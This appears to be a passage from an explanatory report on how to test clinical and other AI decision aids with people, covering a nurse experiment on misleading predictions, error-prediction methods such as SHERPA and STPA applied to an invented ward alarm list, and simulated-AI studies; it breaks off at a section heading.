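Tests also need separate scales for how difficult a case is for the person and for the AI, because a case can be easy for a nurse and hard for an algorithm. A test with only cases that nurses find hard would leave out easy ones on which the AI misleads them. In the laboratory's largest published experiment, much of the damage happened on those easy cases.

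### The nurse experiment

In 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods published a study with 462 participants: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. In the 2025 study, each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for any other patient.

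Every screen showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. On top of that, participants had one of four kinds of help:

- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

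#### What does "120% worse" mean?

These percentages refer to the change in participants' concern, relative to how well they could tell emergency patients from the others without AI. This is why participants could do 120% worse, which would be impossible if the percentages referred to the share of right answers.

Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement is 60% of that gap, or 1.8 points, which would raise an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 8.8. If a misleading prediction makes the rating 100% worse, it falls by the full 3 points to 4, so participants are no more worried about an emergency patient than they would normally be about a stable one. At 120% worse, the rating falls to 3.4.

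This example treats the percentage as the change in one patient's rating. The percentage might instead describe the change in the gap between the two groups' ratings. Then 100% worse would mean that participants rate both groups the same, and 120% worse would mean that they worry slightly more about the stable patients. The first reading fits better with the report in AI Frontiers that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. On either reading, the misleading predictions eliminated participants' unaided ability to tell which patients were emergencies.

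The percentages don't show how many patients would have come to harm. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 6 might still call a doctor, while one whose concern falls from 6 to 5 might not. To estimate missed emergencies from the ratings, a hospital would need to know the level of concern at which its nurses call a doctor.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment had 462 participants, so the average response to each patient should be quite precise. But there were only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions probably depend on a handful of them. A different handful might have given a larger or smaller loss, and adding more nurses would not remove that uncertainty.

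The study also included too few licensed nurses to show whether experience protects people from the AI's mistakes. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but most of the variation was among students. Morey, Rayo and Woods say other studies have found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The GP experiment is mildly consistent with this, since the GPs who resisted wrong advice differed from the others more in their use of a specialist instrument and their confidence than in their age or training.

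The participants and the algorithm had different strengths, which normally suggests that they could do better together than either would alone. The algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants judged easily without help. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for those patients, they lost their advantage. A hospital that compared only the separate scores would have expected the nurses to correct the algorithm on these patients.

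Participants apparently paid far more attention to the prediction, a solid red bar, than to everything else on the screen. According to AI Frontiers, follow-up analyses suggest that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, and that laziness or deliberate delegation did not explain the results. This is plausible but hard to establish from ratings, because a student who found the prediction persuasive could give the same number as one who copied it to finish the exercise.

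The GP experiment tested qualified doctors instead of students and used skin lesions instead of vital signs. It also used a person-first protocol and simulated AI, and a different group of researchers ran it. Despite these differences, it still found moderate gains from right advice and larger losses from wrong advice. However, both experiments measured only first encounters with a tool, the limitation that Berger and colleagues pointed out.

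### Does a test full of AI failures exaggerate the danger?

A developer could object that a test is unfair if the AI is wrong on 20% of test patients but only 1% of real patients, because the test will make the AI look worse than it is.

This is a good objection to averaging the results, and the bird images in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment had the same problem. The objection is much weaker when the results are reported separately. A trial might need thousands of cases to include enough failures at the AI's natural error rate, so a tester has to add extra failures to learn what happens when the AI is wrong. The tester can then weight each result by how common that situation is in real use.

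Let g be the average gain when the advice is good, l the average loss when it is bad, and p the share of cases with bad advice. The AI helps on balance when

(1 − p)g > pl, which is the same as p < g/(g + l).

For the GPs, the gain g was about 14.4 points and the loss l was 24, so the AI would help on balance as long as it was wrong in fewer than 37.5% of cases. It was wrong in 20%, which is why the average rose. For the nurse experiment, the midpoints of the reported ranges give a gain of 60 and a loss of 108, so the break-even error rate is about 36%. It varies from 31% to 41% depending on which ends of the ranges one uses.

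These figures treat a gain and a loss of the same size as equally important. If a loss costs 20 times as much, because wrong advice leads to a missed emergency while right advice only saves some time, the condition becomes p < g/(g + 20l):

| Experiment | Gain | Loss | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, loss costs 20 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs | 14.4 | 24 | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Nurses (illustrative) | 60 | 108 | 36% | 2.7% |

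The nurse figures are only illustrative, because the published percentages describe the best and worst predictions. Most predictions would fall between these extremes and have smaller effects in either direction. Calculating an actual break-even point would require the average gain and loss over the whole range of predictions.

The factor of 20 applies only to the loss if the tool's job is to tell nurses which patients can wait, since right advice then saves a few minutes and wrong advice leaves an emergency unattended. But if right advice about an emergency prevents a miss, that gain also counts 20 times as much. For emergency patients alone, the two factors cancel and the break-even point returns to about 36%. Most tools do some of both, so a tester needs separate error rates for emergencies and for stable patients.

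The error rate of an early-warning tool depends heavily on what counts as advice. Shah, Ginestra and Ungar (2021) simulated the live use of three common scores and two statistical models, each set to catch half of all deteriorations. Only 1.5% to 3.4% of the alerts were right, so even the best tool raised about 28 false alerts for every true one. If "advice" means an alert, more than 96% of it was bad, far beyond any break-even point in the table. If it also includes every time the tool correctly gave no alert, the share of bad advice could be very small. Newer tools may do better, but a developer who quotes a low error rate should still say what the rate is a share of.

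The formula assumes that people react to wrong advice in the test as they would on the ward, which may be false. Participants who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious, so a test with many errors could understate the damage from a rare error after months of good advice. It could also overstate the damage, because experienced users who get feedback may have learned where the tool is weak.

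### Should designers fix failures or help people recover?

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that patching the failures found in testing doesn't by itself make a system safer. No test can cover everything that will happen in real use, so some failures will always remain, and a patch can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from AI errors, including errors nobody expected.

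This follows a distinction in Woods's earlier work. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* describes robustness as dealing with anticipated hazards and extensibility as stretching a system to meet threats nobody could foresee. A patch adds robustness, because people can only fix a failure they know about.

In the break-even formula, the harm from bad advice is its frequency (p) times the loss it causes (l). Patching reduces p only for failures the testers found, while helping people recover reduces l for every failure they can recognise, including those the testers missed.

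Suppose testing finds the faults behind three quarters of an AI's bad advice, and patches fix them without side effects. The harm then falls by 75%, compared with 50% for a display that lets people recover from half of all the AI's errors. But if testing finds the faults behind only a quarter of the bad advice, patching reduces the harm by 25%, and the display is better. The case for helping people recover from errors is therefore strongest when failures are varied and hard to predict. When a few common faults cause most of the harm, a hospital should fix them first. The claim that patching "does not make systems safer" goes too far, although "patching alone is not enough" is sound advice.

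Recovery also has to be selective. To raise the break-even point, a design has to reduce the influence of wrong advice more than the influence of right advice. If a warning label makes nurses half as responsive to all advice, both g and l fall by half and the break-even point does not change. This may be roughly what happened with annotations alone, which had weaker effects than predictions in both directions.

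The first of the laboratory's preliminary design principles, as Ohio State University reports, is that a machine should show people where its assessment doesn't match the real situation, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents the laboratory's fuller set of fourteen heuristics. A display could apply the principle by showing a patient's rising heart rate next to a "low risk" label, so that a nurse could see the conflict. But participants in the nurse experiment already had the vital signs in front of them, and many still went along with misleading predictions. Putting the evidence on the same screen is evidently not enough, and the experiment does not show how to apply the principle successfully.

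The experiment also measured concern but not recovery, which takes time. In a hypothetical scenario from AI Frontiers, an AI weather monitor fails to warn an aircraft's crew of a sudden downdraught. The crew notices only when the plane is losing height, and then has twice the work in half the time. To test a design for this situation, researchers would have to make the AI fail partway through a task and record when people noticed, what they did, and whether they acted in time.

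Researchers outside Ohio State have worked on similar measurements. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks the people and machines in a simulation before, during and after a disturbance. The report's committee considered such methods promising but said they needed more development and validation. The US military research agency DARPA has a programme, described in *EDGE*, to develop tools for designing and testing displays that help operators adapt when something unusual happens. The programme shows that others take the goal seriously but not that anyone has achieved it.

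### Who has used Joint Activity Testing?

Morey, Rayo and Woods developed the method they recommend, and Ohio State University names a licensing manager for it. The known applications come from their own laboratory, CSEL, which has used the method in health care and intelligence analysis. CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* describes a 2021 conference poster about using it in four domains. No independent group seems to have published a use of it. The university also suggests using it for aviation, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles, where the case for it still rests mostly on analogy.

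According to AI Frontiers, every test so far has found significant vulnerabilities in technology that looked impressive on its own, and organisations have used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or invest further in it. Those findings may well be correct, but tests that always find serious problems have not yet shown that the method can identify a sound design. Testing several designs, predicting which would perform best in real use, and then checking the predictions would be more convincing. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests and requires considerable expertise. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide so that simpler versions can be used earlier in the design process.

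The general approach has better independent support than the method itself. Micocci and colleagues separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. This alone revealed that performance fell sharply when the AI was wrong, even though it rose by 7 points on average. Any team that knows the right answers to its test cases can do the same without plotting a curve or extrapolating from one.

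## Finding problems on paper and in models

A team can look for faults in a design before it has anything to test on people. In the 1940s, pilots often retracted the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to retract the flaps. *Error by design* recounts how Chapanis investigated these "pilot errors" and found that the designer had put two identical switches side by side. Anyone who had compared a drawing of the cockpit with what a pilot does after landing could have predicted the mistake.

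An invented example illustrates the main methods. A hospital plans to install an AI that ranks the alarms from patients' monitors so that nurses can go to the most urgent first. One patient is deteriorating, but his blood oxygen still looks normal because his nurse has turned up his oxygen supply. The AI gets the blood oxygen reading from the monitor, but it has no information about the extra oxygen until someone enters it in the chart. Until then, it marks his alarm as low risk.

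### How the work is really done

Task analysis breaks a job down into steps. In the most common form, hierarchical task analysis, the analyst writes down the goal, the operations that achieve it, and a plan for when to do each operation. For the ward, the operations might be:

1. The monitor measures vital signs and sounds an alarm.
2. The nurse adjusts the oxygen and records the change.
3. The AI ranks the ward's alarms.
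4. The nurse reads the list and goes to the patients at the top.
5. The nurse checks the patients marked low risk.
6. The nurse calls a doctor if a patient is deteriorating.

An analyst who took these steps from the hospital's procedures would miss the problem. By watching several shifts, she might learn that nurses turn up the oxygen at once but record it at the end of the round, up to an hour later. She might also notice that nurses glance at quiet patients as they walk past, which isn't in the procedures. A list that sends nurses straight to the top-ranked beds could end those glances.

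Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* describes a real case in which intensive care nurses sometimes gave urgent medicines without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but experienced nurses judged that, for less dangerous drugs, waiting was often riskier. An AI built around the rules might have blocked them. The analysts considered having the nurse record the dose and a doctor review it immediately. The nurses said this could not go into the design, because managers who learned of the practice would try to stop it. Task analysis therefore depends on whether staff can describe what they do without being punished for it.

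### Predicting errors step by step

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) comes from the nuclear and petrochemical industries. The analyst classifies each step of the task analysis as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication. Each type has its own list of possible errors. A person can omit a check, for example, or leave it incomplete, do it at the wrong time or check the wrong thing. The analyst decides which errors are credible, then assesses the consequences, likelihood and seriousness of each, whether a later step would catch it, and what might prevent it.

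Part of the result for the ward could look like this:

| Step | Credible error | Consequence | Caught at | Likelihood | Seriousness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (communication) | Nurse records the oxygen late | AI marks the patient low risk | step 5 | high | high | Oxygen valve reports its own setting |
| 4 (retrieval) | Nurse reads only the top of the list | She misses his alarm | step 5 | high | high | List fits on one screen |
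| 5 (check) | Nurse skips the low-risk patients | Nobody examines him | nowhere | medium | high | Reminder after two hours unseen |

The table shows that the design relies on step 5 to catch two errors, and that nothing catches a failure at step 5.

The likelihood column is the least reliable. SHERPA rates an error "medium" if it has happened once or twice and "high" if it happens frequently, but a system that doesn't exist yet has no history, so the analyst has to guess.

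Human Reliability, a consultancy that offers such analyses, proposes adding prompts about AI. Some cover the AI's failures, such as plausible but false output, and others cover the way people work with it, including over-reliance, boredom during long periods of monitoring, and loss of skill. The prompts are sensible, but the consultancy gives no data on whether they help analysts find more real faults.

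### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The patient on the ward could come to harm even if everyone followed the procedure. The monitor is accurate, and the AI ranks him correctly given the data it has. The nurse records his oxygen level within the hour that hospital policy allows and works down the list as instructed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly.

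System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, where a controller can be a person, a team or a program. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages, which for the ward would go like this:

1. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a preventable death, and the hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody examines.
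2. She draws the control structure. The nurse controls the patient's treatment, the AI influences where the nurse goes, and managers control staffing and the AI's settings. She also draws the feedback that each of them receives.
3. She asks how each control action could become unsafe.
4. She works out why that might happen.

For the third stage, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways for a control action to go wrong. Applied to "the nurse examines the patient", they give:

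| Problem with the action | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Absent | She never goes, because the AI marked him low risk |
| Incorrect | She looks at his blood oxygen but not at how much oxygen he is getting |
| Mistimed | She arrives two hours late |
| Wrong order | She sees two stable patients first |
| Prolonged | She stays with a stable patient while he gets worse |
| Stopped too soon | She leaves before counting his breaths |

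The first row closely resembles an example in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), in which a person has the power to overturn an AI's wrong recommendation but does not.

In the fourth stage, the analyst looks for causes beyond the bedside. Managers might judge nurses by how fast they answer top-ranked alarms, or the AI's supplier might have no reason to change the ranking because nobody tells it about low-ranked patients who later deteriorated. An analyst who applied SHERPA to the six steps above would probably miss both causes, because neither is an error in any of those steps.

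After adding a safeguard, the analyst repeats the process. An extra alarm for every patient whose oxygen has gone up might solve the original problem, but it would also compete with the other alarms for the nurses' attention.

### Who depends on whom

Interdependence analysis comes from Coactive Design, an approach to designing robots as teammates that Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis published in 2014. For each step, the analyst asks who can do it and who can support them. She then works out what each party has to be able to observe about the other, predict about it, and direct it to do. Here are three steps from the ward:

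| Step | Can do it | Can support it | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the oxygen | nurse | AI, by asking for a missing entry | AI needs the valve's setting | nurse needs to know when the AI will ask | nurse needs to be able to postpone the request |
| Rank the alarms | AI, but badly if the chart is out of date | nurse, who knows about the extra oxygen | nurse needs to see which data the AI used | nurse needs to know when the ranking is likely to be wrong | nurse needs to be able to move a patient up |
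| Examine the patient | nurse | AI, by reminding her | AI needs a record of who has been seen | nurse needs to know when reminders come | nurse needs to be able to pass the visit to a colleague |

The second row shows a fault in the design. The nurse has information that the AI lacks, but if the list is read-only, she can't correct the ranking, and other nurses will go on treating the patient as low risk. Training her to be more careful would not solve this.

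Parties can also depend on each other because they need the same thing. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) distinguishes information, which is easy to copy, from physical resources, which are not. The hospital can send the ranking to ten nurses at once, but the only nurse on duty can't be at two bedsides. The paper also turns this kind of analysis into "joint activity graphs", which software can use to coordinate a team while it works. It demonstrates the graphs in games of capture the flag between teams of unmanned vehicles.

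### Rating a design against fourteen heuristics

Once the team has a sketch of the screen, reviewers can rate it. In December 2025, Jalaeian and colleagues published fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for technology that works alongside people. They serve five functions: noticing events (two heuristics), making sense of them (two), adapting (three), shifting perspective (two) and coordinating (five). Four of the heuristics apply directly to the alarm list.

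**Data in context.** A display should show current values beside past values, expectations and related information. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner whose resting heart rate is so low that it keeps setting off hospital alarms. Showing his usual heart rate beside the alarm threshold makes it obvious that the threshold is wrong for him. On the invented ward, plotting the steady blood oxygen level beside the rising oxygen supply would show that the patient is getting worse, which staff could not see from the blood oxygen level alone.

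**Minimum viable technology assertiveness** is the principle that technology should push its output on people no harder than necessary, because misleading output does more damage when it interrupts forcefully. From least to most assertive, technology can do nothing, display, highlight, recommend, interrupt, stop the user's work or take over. Anything that filters information or draws an inference counts as at least moderately assertive. A silent ranked list is therefore as assertive as an explicit recommendation, because the nurse is likely to see the lowest-ranked patient last.

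**Modulating involvement.** People need the time as well as the ability to take over from the automation. If the hospital cuts a nursing post because the AI now sorts the alarms, the remaining nurses may have no time to check low-risk patients. The design would then violate this heuristic even though nothing on the screen had changed.

**Conveying anomaly and misalignment.** A display should show where the AI's assessment doesn't fit the situation, as the last section explained. Jalaeian and colleagues want it to show, at minimum, the current state of the world, how and why the AI interprets it that way, and how the two differ. The alarm list could show "oxygen last recorded 55 minutes ago" beside the low-risk label.

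Reviewers score each heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and write a short reason for the score. The original alarm list might get a 1 for data in context and a 4 for distinguishable signals, so the designer would know to start with data in context.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew up a set of requirements, or heuristics, from 120 articles on display design, psychology and related subjects. Eight practitioners with one to fifteen years' experience in design or human factors tried them out on five designs. After the researchers revised the heuristics, thirteen other practitioners with up to 25 years' experience were trained, and each rated two technologies. The researchers then used these practitioners' scores, reasons and comments to revise the heuristics again.

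This feedback can show that the heuristics are clearly worded and that practitioners find them usable, but not that they predict failures in use. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. A fairly simple study would be to rate several displays against the heuristics, test the displays with participants, and see whether people did worse with the low-rated ones.

The result may be mixed. Two of the fourteen heuristics call for explanations of the AI's decisions, and a display could score a 5 for explanation and still mislead the nurse. In the MRI and ECG experiments described earlier, explanations made some doctors worse at resisting wrong advice.

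### Simulating who needs what, and when

A table of dependencies doesn't show how the work unfolds over time. IJtsma and Hargis (2025) add timing with the Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit (JSAT) in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*. They developed JSAT at Ohio State University, where Joint Activity Testing was also developed.

JSAT represents work as a network with two kinds of nodes. Functions are actions, such as "rank the alarms", and resources are what those actions use or produce, such as "oxygen record" or "ranked list". Arrows between the nodes show, for example, that a late oxygen record affects the ranking, which affects whom the nurse examines. The nodes sit in four layers. Two contain the resources and functions of the task itself. The other two contain what the parties need to stay coordinated, such as the nurse's awareness of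 what the AI is doing, and the work of maintaining that coordination, such as monitoring or redirecting the AI. Designers often leave out this coordination work when they estimate how much time a machine will save.

#### A robot in a damaged nuclear plant

IJtsma and Hargis demonstrated JSAT on a ground robot that drives through earthquake debris at a nuclear plant while a remote operator helps steer it. They first analysed the network without running it. One measure, modularity, is higher when each party's functions depend more on one another than on the other party's, so higher modularity should mean that the parties need to coordinate less.

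Modularity would have been 0.285 if the roles had matched the network's natural clusters. The best possible value under the chosen division of authority was 0.082. The worst was −0.163, when the operator planned the path but the robot located the obstacles and worked out its own position, so the operator constantly needed information from the robot. These figures predict where coordination will be hard, but nobody measured the effort of real operators.

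They then simulated the drive 135 times, with fifteen limits on how old a plan could be and nine distances that the robot and operator could look ahead, from 2.5 to 20 metres. If the plan was 25 seconds old and the limit was 20, the simulation made a new plan before the robot chose its next stop, and updated the obstacle map if necessary. It counted how often the robot or operator needed information from the other, and recorded when the robot entered an unsafe area.

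With a longer view ahead, the robot could safely follow an older plan and needed fewer exchanges. In one run with a shorter view, following a plan more than 35 seconds old would have sent the robot into debris. With a view of 15 metres, the plan could be 100 seconds old. The 100-second figure is outside the stated range of 0 to 70 seconds, so either there were further runs or one of the numbers is wrong. Each distance had a minimum number of exchanges. Fewer led the robot into danger, and more added work without making the drive safer. IJtsma and Hargis suggest helping operators plan further ahead and showing them how old the current plan is.

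#### The same trade-off on the ward

Simple arithmetic shows a similar trade-off for the alarm list. Suppose a nurse has ten low-risk patients and needs three minutes to check each one, so a full round takes 30 minutes. A round every hour takes half her time, one every two hours a quarter, and one every four hours an eighth. If the AI starts misranking a patient at a random moment, that patient waits on average half an hour, one hour or two hours, respectively, for the next check. A JSAT model could also include the nurse's other work and delays in recording oxygen.

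IJtsma and Hargis made JSAT's simulated people and robots act instantly and without mistakes, so that any difficulty must come from the design and the environment. They argue that a way of working that is hard for perfect agents will certainly be hard for real ones. But a plan that works in the simulation may still fail on the ward because the nurse is tired, gets interrupted, or believes the low-risk label. They present JSAT as a tool for exploring designs, not for validating them, and have demonstrated it on only this one case.

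### Did the predicted errors happen?

Researchers have compared SHERPA predictions with what people went on to do, or said they had done, in at least three settings.

Stanton and Baber summarise their earlier work on London Underground ticket machines. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, and nine of them occurred in a sample of over 300 purchases. An expert using a rival method, which compares the user's actions with the machine's possible states, predicted ten types, all of which occurred. The study had only two analysts, both experts.

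In their next study, Stanton and Baber asked groups of 36 novice students to predict errors in buying chocolate from a vending machine, and compared the answers with the nine types of error that observers saw in 75 purchases. Students using SHERPA predicted more of the real errors than students who relied on their own judgement after a lecture on human error, but they also raised more false alarms than those using the rival method. The SHERPA students had an extra hour of training and a ready-made task analysis, so SHERPA's lists of errors may not be the only reason they predicted more of the real errors. When other students repeated their analyses, the results were only moderately consistent, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 across the two methods.

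In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues studied an automated landing in a modern airliner. Eight engineering graduates with no aviation background predicted the errors pilots would make. The researchers then surveyed 46 pilots of that aircraft, who reported 57 types of error. Together, the graduates had predicted 52 of these, with four false alarms. The researchers put the validity of the pooled predictions at about 0.9, which they call exceptionally high, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

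The results for individual analysts make this hard to accept. At the second attempt, they scored 0.71 and found 65% of the errors on average, and 47% of their predictions were false alarms. Even the most cautious analyst raised 27 false alarms, so the pooled list can't have only four if pooling means keeping every error that at least one analyst predicted. The individual results are also based on about 104 real errors instead of 57, so the two sets of figures must use different counting methods.

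Pooling analysts' predictions would not necessarily raise the score. Suppose three analysts with the average results work independently and keep everything that any of them predicts. They would find about 96% of the errors instead of 65%, but they would also flag about 53% of the things that never go wrong, up from 22%, so their score would still be 0.71. Several analysts are probably worth having when a missed error could kill someone, but the team then has to sort through a much longer list of predicted errors.

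The survey also favored SHERPA. Its questions came partly from the task analysis that the graduates used, so errors outside that analysis were less likely to come up, although pilots could add their own. An error counted if a single pilot had made it or knew of a colleague who had. The results also confirm that the likelihood of an error is hard to guess. A published extract from the analysis rates the likelihood of turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob as "medium", meaning it has happened once or twice, but 78% of the 46 pilots said they had done it themselves.

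The evidence for STPA is less direct. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack and Read compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms, but these rates were measured against a benchmark analysis, not observed accidents. Each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was more skilled. Other testing has found only weak to moderate reliability and validity for STPA.

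All three SHERPA comparisons involved people operating buttons and knobs. A nurse who believes a wrong ranking makes a different kind of mistake, so analysts' success at predicting slips on a control panel is weak evidence that they can predict that kind.

### Which method to use

The methods find different faults, so a hospital can't simply choose the one with the best validation record. These studies did not compare costs, so the costs below are rough judgements.

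| Method | Main cost | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | days of watching and interviewing | gaps between rules and practice | practices that staff hide, habits the AI will create | supplies the steps for other methods, makes few predictions itself |
| SHERPA | slow and repetitive, though novices can learn it in hours | slips and omissions at a given step | causes outside the listed steps | comparisons with real errors, none involving AI advice |
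| STPA | a model of the wider organisation | missing feedback, conflicting controls | how often a fault will occur | mostly comparisons with other analyses |
| Interdependence analysis | one table per task | missing information or authority | timing and workload | a reasoned case for its use in design |
| Fourteen heuristics | a few trained reviewers and a design to rate | faults in a display | most faults beyond the display | practitioner feedback |
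| JSAT | building and running a model | clashes of timing, hidden coordination work | mistakes, delays, misplaced trust | one simulated case |

Task analysis should come first, since an error in the list of steps carries over into whatever the team does next. For the alarm list, STPA and interdependence analysis are probably the best use of the next few days, because they can expose the missing oxygen data and the read-only ranking while both are still easy to fix. SHERPA is slow, so the hospital might reserve it for the steps where an error would be most serious, such as the check on low-risk patients. A simulation is worth building if the arithmetic suggests that nurses will be short of time.

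Only tests with participants can estimate how many nurses would accept the wrong label. The analysis can supply a case to use in those tests, in which a patient's blood oxygen looks normal, their oxygen supply has gone up, and their chart is an hour out of date.

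## Trying out a design before the AI works

The invented hospital now has a sketch of its alarm list and a test case, the patient whose extra oxygen nobody has charted, but it doesn't have the AI yet. To find out what nurses do when the patient is wrongly labelled low risk, the hospital can write the label itself and put it on a mock-up of the screen.

A simulated-AI study tests a design before the AI works. The experimenters can script the advice beforehand, as in the earlier experiment with GPs and skin lesions, or a hidden person can produce it live. Researchers call the live version "Wizard of Oz", after the ordinary man in the story who poses as a wizard from behind a screen. According to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), researchers first used it to test whether speech and language programs would be workable. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for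 Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the "wizard" watched a designer's screen from another location and typed messages, which the designer heard in the assistant's synthetic voice.

Experimenters who simulate the AI can decide how often it is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how confidently it words them, whereas they can't choose which cases a working AI gets wrong.

### Running the study

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of various plates of food was above a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. The hospital could adapt their set-up like this:

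1. Choose one design question, such as whether nurses should see the risk label before or after they assess the patient, and make a mock-up for each answer.
2. Collect about 24 past cases with known outcomes. Decide in advance which ones the AI will get wrong, and include the oxygen case and some patients whom nurses find easy.
3. Write the advice for every case, including its wording and any confidence figure.
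4. Fix the positions of the errors. In the food study, the AI was always wrong on questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, but the food shown there varied. Everyone therefore met the first error at the same point, and each half of the session had three errors.
5. Let each nurse use both mock-ups, in random order, and have a separate group work without AI.
6. Record the nurse's first answer if the protocol asks for one, the advice, her final decision, the time she took and which data she opened. Leave questions about trust and preference to the end, because they draw attention to the AI.
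7. Tell the nurses afterwards that the AI was simulated, and score the cases with right and wrong advice separately.

In the food study, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with a recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. This was a large augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was designed to be right 75% of the time. The questions were yes-or-no, so people without AI did no better than guessing. They therefore had less good judgement for wrong advice to undermine than a nurse would.

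Separate scores for right and wrong advice let a team compare designs before anyone knows how accurate the AI will be. Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates as examples, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. With right advice, people scored 78% with the examples and 81% with the list. With wrong advice, they scored 63% and 48%. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the expected scores are:

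- examples: 0.78p + 0.63(1 − p)
- list: 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.83, so the examples are better with a less accurate AI and the list is better with a more accurate one. But the 3-point difference when the advice was right could be due to chance, in which case the examples may be at least as good at any accuracy. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a 95% accurate AI the way they treated this one. A careful team would check this by running the study again at a second level of accuracy.

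A simulated AI is well suited to testing the decision protocol, layout, wording and how forcefully the system should interrupt. It can also show roughly how accurate an AI would have to be to help, but not how often the real AI will be wrong or which people it will be wrong about.

### Invented errors and real ones

People are poor at imitating a machine's mistakes. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, gave ten design students the job of playing an image-recognition system in a smart kitchen. For each ingredient, the students could send the right label or one of four errors:

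- a similarity error, such as taking sugar for salt
- a wild error, such as taking sugar for a carrot
- a segmentation error, where the system picks out the wrong part of the scene
- no answer at all

All ten people simulating the AI had worked with machine learning before. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly ever gave unrelated answers, which felt unnatural to them. They made the AI fail on coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, partly because some of them didn't know what coconut oil looked like. When the target accuracy was 50%, they averaged 59%. They also gave higher confidence scores to right answers than to wrong ones, although a real system can be just as confident when it is wrong. Participants in such a study might learn to trust the confidence score and then find it much less informative on the ward.

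Ten students from one faculty are a small sample, but the remedy Jansen and Colombo suggest is easy to apply. The team sets the number of errors of each type beforehand and software assigns them at random, so the hidden person only has to give the right answer. That works for ingredients, which anyone can recognise. But nobody watching a patient live knows whether he will deteriorate, so the hospital needs past cases whose outcomes are known.

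Random errors are still unrealistic because a real AI's errors cluster on certain patients. This matters if nurses could learn to recognise those patients. The hospital can make the errors more realistic by scripting ones that follow from the AI's design, such as the low-risk label on the patient with uncharted oxygen. Any AI that lacks the oxygen data is likely to make that mistake.

Chatbots are much harder to script because their answers are open-ended and depend on what the person types. *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty of designing for AI to uncertainty about what it can do and to the complexity of its output, and a chatbot has both problems. For example, in a study of medical chatbots, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and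 colleagues, 2026), two people typed very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, an inconsistency that few scriptwriters would have anticipated.

A team that plans to use a language model can usually put a real one into the mock-up. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) describes two ways of doing this for an assistant that watches engineers design a bracket. The researchers replayed videos of earlier sessions, stopped at any moment and generated what the model would have said. In live sessions, a hidden person passed the model's messages on to the user. The model often misread what the user was doing in these live sessions, so the researchers split reading the situation and writing the message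 into separate steps.

Neither method gives a fair estimate of joint performance. The engineer in a recording can't react to a new message, and a hidden person who holds back bad messages makes the assistant look better than it will be on its own. The team could log the messages the hidden person blocks and report how many there were.

### Asking people to predict the AI

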